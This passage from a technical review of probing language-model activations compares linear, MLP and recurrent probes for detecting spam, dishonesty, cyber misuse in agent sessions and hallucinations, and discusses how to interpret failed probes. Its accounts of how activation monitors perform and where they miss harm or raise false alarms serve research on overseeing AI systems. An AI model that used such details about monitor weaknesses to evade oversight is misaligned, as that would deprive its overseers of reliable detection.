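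The additional negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, possibly because they show which differences between activations are irrelevant to the label. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was at most 0.007. The additional negatives were less useful when the probes moved from emails to text messages. With 1 to 10 positives, they raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by 0.031.

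Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam. Using this spam to double the number of positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using it to multiply the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the language model's style. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge, so a handful of examples may not be enough for subtler kinds of misbehaviour.

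In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026), by contrast, had more than a million labelled passages. They monitored long sessions in which Beam, the company's own language model, or another model used tools. A language model divided each session into passages, such as a request or an action, and labelled each one harmful or harmless.

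Their probe is recurrent, like the GRUs that stored sequences as onions. A small MLP reduces each token's activation to 64 numbers, which then update a memory of 128 numbers, so the score can depend on everything that came before. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable numbers. Alfano and colleagues set each detector's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, and obtained these test results (in percent):

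| Detector | Harmful passages caught | Harmless passages flagged | Harmful sessions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent probe | 93.1 | 10.8 | 94.1 |
| MLP probe | 83.3 | 8.7 | 92.7 |
| Attention probe | 88.4 | 16.7 | 93.0 |
| Kimi K3 as a text classifier | 72.7 | 7.2 | 92.6 |

The recurrent probe was much better than Kimi K3 at locating harm within a session, but only slightly better at recognising that a session contained any. Its lead is partly due to training, since Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on this task but only gave Kimi a written policy. They didn't include a linear probe, so the comparison doesn't show whether the nonlinear units were necessary.

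Extra data helped the recurrent probe, the more complex one, most. With 10,000 labelled passages, the recurrent and MLP probes were about equally good. With more passages, the recurrent probe improved more than the MLP, and it was still improving at about a million passages.

The labels also determined what the probe was good at. When Alfano and colleagues gave a recurrent probe one label per session instead of one per passage, its score for finding harmful requests fell from 0.900 to 0.641 on a version of AUROC that counts only false-alarm rates up to 10%. But its score for detecting harmful sessions rose from 0.947 to 0.958.

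AUROC was misleading on isolated requests. The recurrent probe had a higher AUROC than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another text classifier (0.962 against 0.953), but the text classifier scored higher when only false-alarm rates up to 10% counted (0.893 against 0.867). Text classifiers also flagged at most 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.56% for the recurrent probe, 0.65% for the MLP and 1.62% for the attention probe.

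Even a small probe takes some compute to run. With 64 simultaneous users, Beam produced text 4.8% more slowly when the probe shared its processors. Giving the probe its own processor cut the slowdown to 0.6%, but the model could then no longer use that processor.

### Is one direction enough to detect false answers?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether linear probes are good enough to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model. Lee, Seo and Lim (August 2026) found in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* that simple linear probes are enough. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (November 2026) found in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* that MLPs do better.

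Lee and colleagues used pairs of factual and hallucinated texts, which avoids differences that arise when a model writes its own answers. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights had an average AUROC of 0.952, as good as or better than twelve alternatives.

They explain this using the difference between the two classes' average activations, δ = μ₁ − μ₀. Scoring each activation h by δ·h gave an AUROC of 0.834. Let Σ describe how activations vary within each class. The weights Σ⁻¹δ are better than δ because they give less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. Σ is hard to estimate with thousands of coordinates, but a stabilised estimate raised the AUROC to 0.920, closing 73% of the gap between δ·h and logistic regression. All three methods are linear, so the gap comes from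 how well each one sets its weights.

Lee and colleagues also removed the direction δ from the activations, and detection fell to chance. This is weaker evidence that a linear probe is enough for this task than the comparison with the twelve alternatives, because they measured detection with logistic regression. Once both classes have the same average activation, the best-fitting logistic regression has all its weights at zero, whatever nonlinear signal remains. This happens in the XOR example, where both classes average (0.5, 0.5).

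Bhandari and colleagues had three smaller models answer trivia questions themselves. With ordinary labels of "correct" and "incorrect", a probe can exploit clues such as the length of the answer. To prevent this, they appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right:

| Model's answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 |
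| Correct | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

All four cases were equally common, so neither the answer nor the appended word could predict the label by itself. Bhandari and colleagues trained the probes on one dataset, TriviaQA, and also tested them on two others. This table compares the MLP's AUROC with that of the best linear probe:

| Model | TriviaQA: linear | MLP | HaluEval: linear | MLP | PopQA: linear | MLP |
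|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.711 | 0.759 | 0.703 | 0.745 | 0.558 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.633 | 0.710 | 0.661 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.632 | 0.732 | 0.671 | 0.678 | 0.672 | 0.573 |

The MLP led by 0.05 to 0.10 on TriviaQA and was best in five of the six transfer tests. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the models' information about correctness.

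Their label makes this conclusion doubtful, because it is the negated XOR of the appended word and the answer's correctness. If an activation held only those two facts, each along its own direction, a linear probe would do no better than chance on this label, but an MLP could compare the two facts itself. The MLP probe for disc colour on Othello-GPT may have made a similar comparison.

The linear probes scored above chance, so the models must have done part of the comparison by the time they processed the appended word. The MLP may have done more of the comparison itself, so its lead doesn't show that the models store correctness nonlinearly. Nor does it contradict Lee and colleagues, whose probes predicted the property directly.

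Bhandari and colleagues also trained MLPs, but no linear probes, on the ordinary labels, without an appended word. The MLPs trained on the four-case labels beat these MLPs in five of the six transfer tests, which is a good practical reason to use four-case labels. This comparison doesn't show whether a linear probe trained on the ordinary labels would have done as well as an MLP.

Whoever runs the detector chooses the appended word, so they could help settle this by always appending "True", which would make correctness the label. Nanda similarly trained a linear colour probe only on Othello's odd-numbered moves. If a linear probe trained with "True" always appended did as well as an MLP, the MLP's lead on the four-case labels would probably come from the comparison.

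## What does a failed probe show?

A probe meant as a detector is useless if it fails, but researchers who study what a network represents often want to learn something from the failure. They observe only that probes from one family, trained with one procedure on a certain number of examples, did not predict one label from the activations at one layer and position.

Early probing papers often drew stronger conclusions from a failed probe than newer papers do. Belinkov quotes Hupkes and colleagues, who took low accuracy to suggest that the information "is not represented in the hidden state". By contrast, *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a model saw a benchmark in training, treats a linear probe's failure as weak evidence of absence. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies a similar rule to interventions. If an intervention has no effect, the verdict is only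 "not established", because the network may use an untested pathway.

A language model's activation almost always determines the text it came from, so a property is unlikely to be absent in the strict sense, even if no practical probe could extract it (as with encrypted activations). When researchers say that a property is absent, they usually mean that the network has not yet computed it. For example, an activation may identify France before any layer has retrieved its capital, Paris.

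### Other explanations and how to check them

A failed probe has at least six possible explanations:

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The network has not worked out the property there | Rule out the other explanations, and find a similar property that the same probe can read |
| The activation holds the property in another form | Train a more expressive probe, with its own control task |
| The label is badly framed | Redefine it, as researchers did for Othello by replacing a disc's colour with its owner |
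| The property is at another layer or token | Probe other layers and positions |
| There is too little data | Plot accuracy against the number of training examples, and work out how small an effect the test set could detect |
| The probe is badly trained | Look at its fit to the training data, try other settings, and plant a signal that it should find |

To plant a signal, we give each example a random label y, either 1 or −1, choose a direction v of length 1, and change each activation to

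h′ = h + a·y·v

If the original activations have a normal distribution along v with standard deviation σ, a threshold along v gives the correct label with probability Φ(a/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a = σ, this is 84%. If a linear probe is at chance on these activations, the problem is its training or the amount of data. We can vary a to find the weakest signal that the probe detects. An MLP probe also needs a nonlinear test, such as two random bits planted along different directions with their XOR as the label, because the first test only shows whether it can detect a linear signal.

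*Before the Choice*, which tests whether a language model represents the paths it decides not to take, shows how much such a check can matter. Gemma 4 31B read the rules of a small graph with two branches and had to choose branch A or B. A low-rank bilinear probe then had to use the activation just before the answer to pick out, from six candidates, the second state on the branch the model didn't choose. The study had already excluded three other models whose choices were little better than chance, because a probe's failure would be hard to interpret if the model couldn't do the task.

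On test data nobody had looked at before, the probe was right about both graphs in a matched pair only 2.0% of the time. Guessing would give 2.8%, and a classifier that used the model's choice and a few simple features of the text got 19.5%. The probe's failure is very weak evidence that Gemma doesn't represent the path, because a follow-up showed that probes of this design could not even reliably recover some labels printed in the prompt. The design represented each candidate by its word vectors alone, without any context, which may have made the task too hard for the probe.

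Comparisons between probes can also miss real differences when the test set is small. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, measured the power of these comparisons, which is the probability of detecting a difference that exists. Researchers usually want a power of at least 0.8. With linear probes for verb tense, 1,024 test sentences were too few to distinguish BERT from GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, but 4,096 were enough.

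Zhu and colleagues compared a linear probe with a small MLP at detecting swapped neighbouring words, and even 16,384 test sentences were too few to tell their performance apart. They concluded that the two probes did not really differ on this task. But they inferred this from a failure to find a difference, and it may not hold for other MLPs or networks. Conneau and colleagues, for instance, generally got better results from MLPs.

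### A ladder of decoders

If one probe fails, a natural next step is to try progressively stronger ones. *Steerable but Not Decodable* did this for 12 tasks, such as forming a plural or naming a capital, on six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The weakest probe is the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix to an earlier activation, without any training. The next is a tuned lens, which first adjusts the scale and offset of each coordinate to make the activation resemble the final one. The strongest is an MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units.

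A decoder passed if it put the right token among its top ten for at least about 10% of examples at its best layer. The MLP also needed a selectivity of at least 0.05 over a control task with shuffled answers. These are the numbers of model–task combinations at each rung:

| Lowest rung that passed | Combinations (of 72) |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| MLP probe | 5 |
| None | 5 |

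The bottom row attracted attention because steering worked in all five cases. The steering vector was the average activation for prompts with 15 worked examples minus the average for prompts with none. When the researcher added this vector to the activation of a plain prompt, the models answered correctly 44% to 90% of the time. The paper concludes that steering can act through information that none of the decoders it tested can find.

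However, successful steering doesn't show that the activation the probes read contained the answer. The steering vector comes from other prompts and specifies the task. The paper describes these vectors as instructions. The model often receives the vector in an early layer, so it still has many layers left to work out the answer. The original activation needs to identify the word or country in the question, but it doesn't have to contain the answer.

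There is also a problem with the ladder itself, because a higher rung should be able to read whatever a lower one can. These are the top-ten scores for six tasks on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Logit lens | MLP probe | MLP on control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural of a noun | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Capital of a country | 0.822 | 0.000 | 0.049 |
| Past tense of a verb | 0.756 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
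| Category of a thing | 0.337 | 0.941 | 0.169 |
| First letter of a word | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 |
| Colour of an object | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 |

Across all six models, the logit lens could read 61 combinations, which are in effect a positive control for the MLP. The MLP's scores at its best layer fail the paper's own test on 41 of them.

The probe likely failed on plurals because it had to learn a separate row of output weights for every token in the vocabulary, starting from scratch. None of the test words appeared in the training data, so the plural of a test noun had usually never been a correct answer, and training had only taught the probe to give that token a low score. The probe could learn first letters, categories and colours because the same ones recur across words. The logit lens avoids this problem because it uses the model's own output matrix, which already has a useful row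 for every token.

Most of the five failures at the top of the ladder are not very informative. Three of them involve colours, where ten guesses cover nearly all the possible answers. On the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, the control score for colours was 0.985, so even a perfect probe would have had a selectivity of only 0.015 and failed the test. A fourth failure is naming synonyms, again on Mistral, where the right answer had probably rarely appeared in training.

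The remaining failure was on the first letters of words in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The MLP's selectivity there was 0.02, while the same kind of probe reached 0.14 to 0.57 on the other five models. This suggests that this model's activations differ from theirs, but poor training could also explain the gap. The probes for this model had the highest median training loss of the six (2.40, compared with 0.68 for the instruction-tuned Gemma), and each probe had only 30 passes over the data, with a single weight update per pass.

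The five combinations that only the MLP could read don't prove nonlinear encoding, because the ladder has no trained linear probe. Steering failed in one of the five, the word-capitalisation task on the base version of Mistral.

### The gap between two readouts

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, makes practical use of failed readouts. The steering vectors here are of a different kind, each being the difference between the average activation for prompts with one answer, such as "Spanish", and the average for prompts with other answers. Billa examines whether one can predict where adding the vector will make that one answer more likely.

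At each layer, Billa compares the accuracy of two readouts:

logit lens: W · Norm(h)

MLP readout: W · Norm(h + f(h))

W is the model's output matrix, Norm is its final normalisation, and f is a trained MLP with 512 hidden units. The probe gap is the MLP accuracy minus the logit-lens accuracy. This MLP keeps the model's output matrix, so it doesn't have to learn each possible answer from scratch.

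Billa distinguishes three cases. If the MLP readout and the logit lens both have low accuracy, the model doesn't yet represent the concept at that layer, and no steering method will work. If only the MLP is accurate, the concept is present but simple steering fails. If the logit lens is accurate too, simple steering should work. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", the MLP readout on Gemma 2 2B was over 90% accurate from layer 5, but the logit lens's accuracy stayed at zero until layer 18. Steering had no effect at layer 13 but did at layer 24.

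The logit lens, not the gap, is the predictor that Billa tests most thoroughly. The test used up to 24 pairs of answers, such as Europe and Asia, and compared the lens's best accuracy for each pair with the largest effect of steering. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that both measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Pairs included | Pythia 2.8B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
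|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logit-lens accuracy above 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Part of the high correlation comes from pairs where the lens and steering both score close to zero. Without them, the prediction is much weaker on two of the models, and only 9 to 14 pairs remain on each. The lens can also be wrong about a concept. Its accuracy for "even" and "odd" was 0.27 on Gemma, but steering raised the probability of the target answer by less than 0.01. The steering vector pointed towards more than 13,000 other tokens more strongly than towards "odd".

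Billa interprets a large probe gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding, which the evidence doesn't fully support. The largest gap was for geography questions on Gemma, where the MLP readout reached 100% and the logit lens at most 28%. But the logit lens is only one particular linear map. A tuned lens, which adds only a trained linear map and an offset, raised the accuracy at layer 22 from 26% to 70%, closing much of the gap without any nonlinear function.

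The MLP may also have learned part of the task. Gemma answered only 60% of the geography questions correctly, so the MLP was right on many questions that Gemma got wrong, and Billa didn't run a control task. A logistic regression probe was over 93% accurate at every layer in all five groups of prompts, but this is weaker evidence of a linear code than it seems. If the probe's task was to recognise the target answer, a probe that always predicted "no" would have been right 98% of the time for sequences and 90% for geography.

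One of the two steering papers found that steering works where the logit lens fails, and the other found that steering fails there too. Both can be right because they used different kinds of vectors. Billa's vectors push the model towards a particular answer, so it matters whether the output matrix maps that direction to the answer. A vector that conveys an instruction can work without resembling any answer. A failed logit lens is therefore a useful warning about steering towards a particular answer, but it is poor evidence that information is missing.

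### When a failure is informative

A negative result is stronger evidence when a comparable probe succeeds under the same conditions. Ideally, the two probes have the same architecture and training procedure, read the same layer and position, and use similar amounts of data and a similar number of possible labels. Most flaws in the method would then make both probes fail.

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* comes close to this ideal. It studies the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The researchers trained probes on the activation at a caption's final token to identify a colour or spatial relation in the caption. They then changed one word, such as "on" to "beneath", and checked whether the probe predicted the new word. The score is the probe's accuracy minus chance, so its maximum is about 0.92 for colours and 0.94 for relations. For comparison, they trained the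 same probes on word counts, which don't depend on CLIP.

At the last layer, linear probes on the final token scored 0.312 on colours, nearly as high as the 0.332 they reached from word counts. On relations they scored only 0.070, compared with 0.372 from word counts. The colour result makes it unlikely that the final token was a bad place to look in general or that linear probes can't work there. At the tokens of the relation word, a linear probe scored 0.930 on relations. So CLIP keeps the relation where it occurs but doesn't carry much of it to the final token in a form a linear probe can read.

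The remaining possibility is that the final token holds the relation nonlinearly. The researchers therefore repeated the test on one split of the data with an MLP that had two hidden layers:

| Input for spatial relations | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| Layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| Layer 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| Layer 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Layer 12 (last) | 0.066 | 0.086 |
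| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 |

The MLP helps a lot at layer 2 but hardly at all at the end. If later layers had merely put the relation into a simple nonlinear form, the MLP should have kept its advantage. This suggests that the relation becomes much harder to extract as the caption passes through the network.

The last row shows why the MLP's score shouldn't be treated as an upper limit. On word counts, the MLP did much worse than the linear probe, although it had enough hidden units to reproduce the linear probe exactly. It had only about 1,200 training captions, and a fifth of those were held out to decide when to stop training. The MLP's score of 0.086 at the last layer is therefore a lower bound on what a nonlinear probe could read there. The researchers also say they can't fully rule out a nonlinear code.

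They also found that the size of the loss depends on the length of the captions, most of which had five sentences. When they kept only the sentence with the changed word, the linear probe's score for relations at the last layer rose from 0.066 to 0.487. That was still only 52% of the score from word counts, compared with 98% for colours. Some of the original loss therefore came from squeezing several sentences into one activation, but even with one sentence, the loss was much larger for relations than for colours.

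A study may have too little data to detect a realistic effect even when its positive controls work. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) reports an analysis of physiological measurements from individual people that found no effect, although its positive controls worked. Only a statistical power calculation showed that, with 30 trials per person, the analysis could not have detected any plausible effect.

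*Before the Choice* later ran a better experiment, in which the probe passed its positive controls. The two graphs in each pair differed in which of two states on the unchosen side led onwards, while the model's choice and the probe's information about each candidate stayed the same. The probe picked the right state 52.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50% (p = 0.18). That p-value implies a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the result is evidence against a true accuracy much above 57% for this probe, but it is compatible with 54%.
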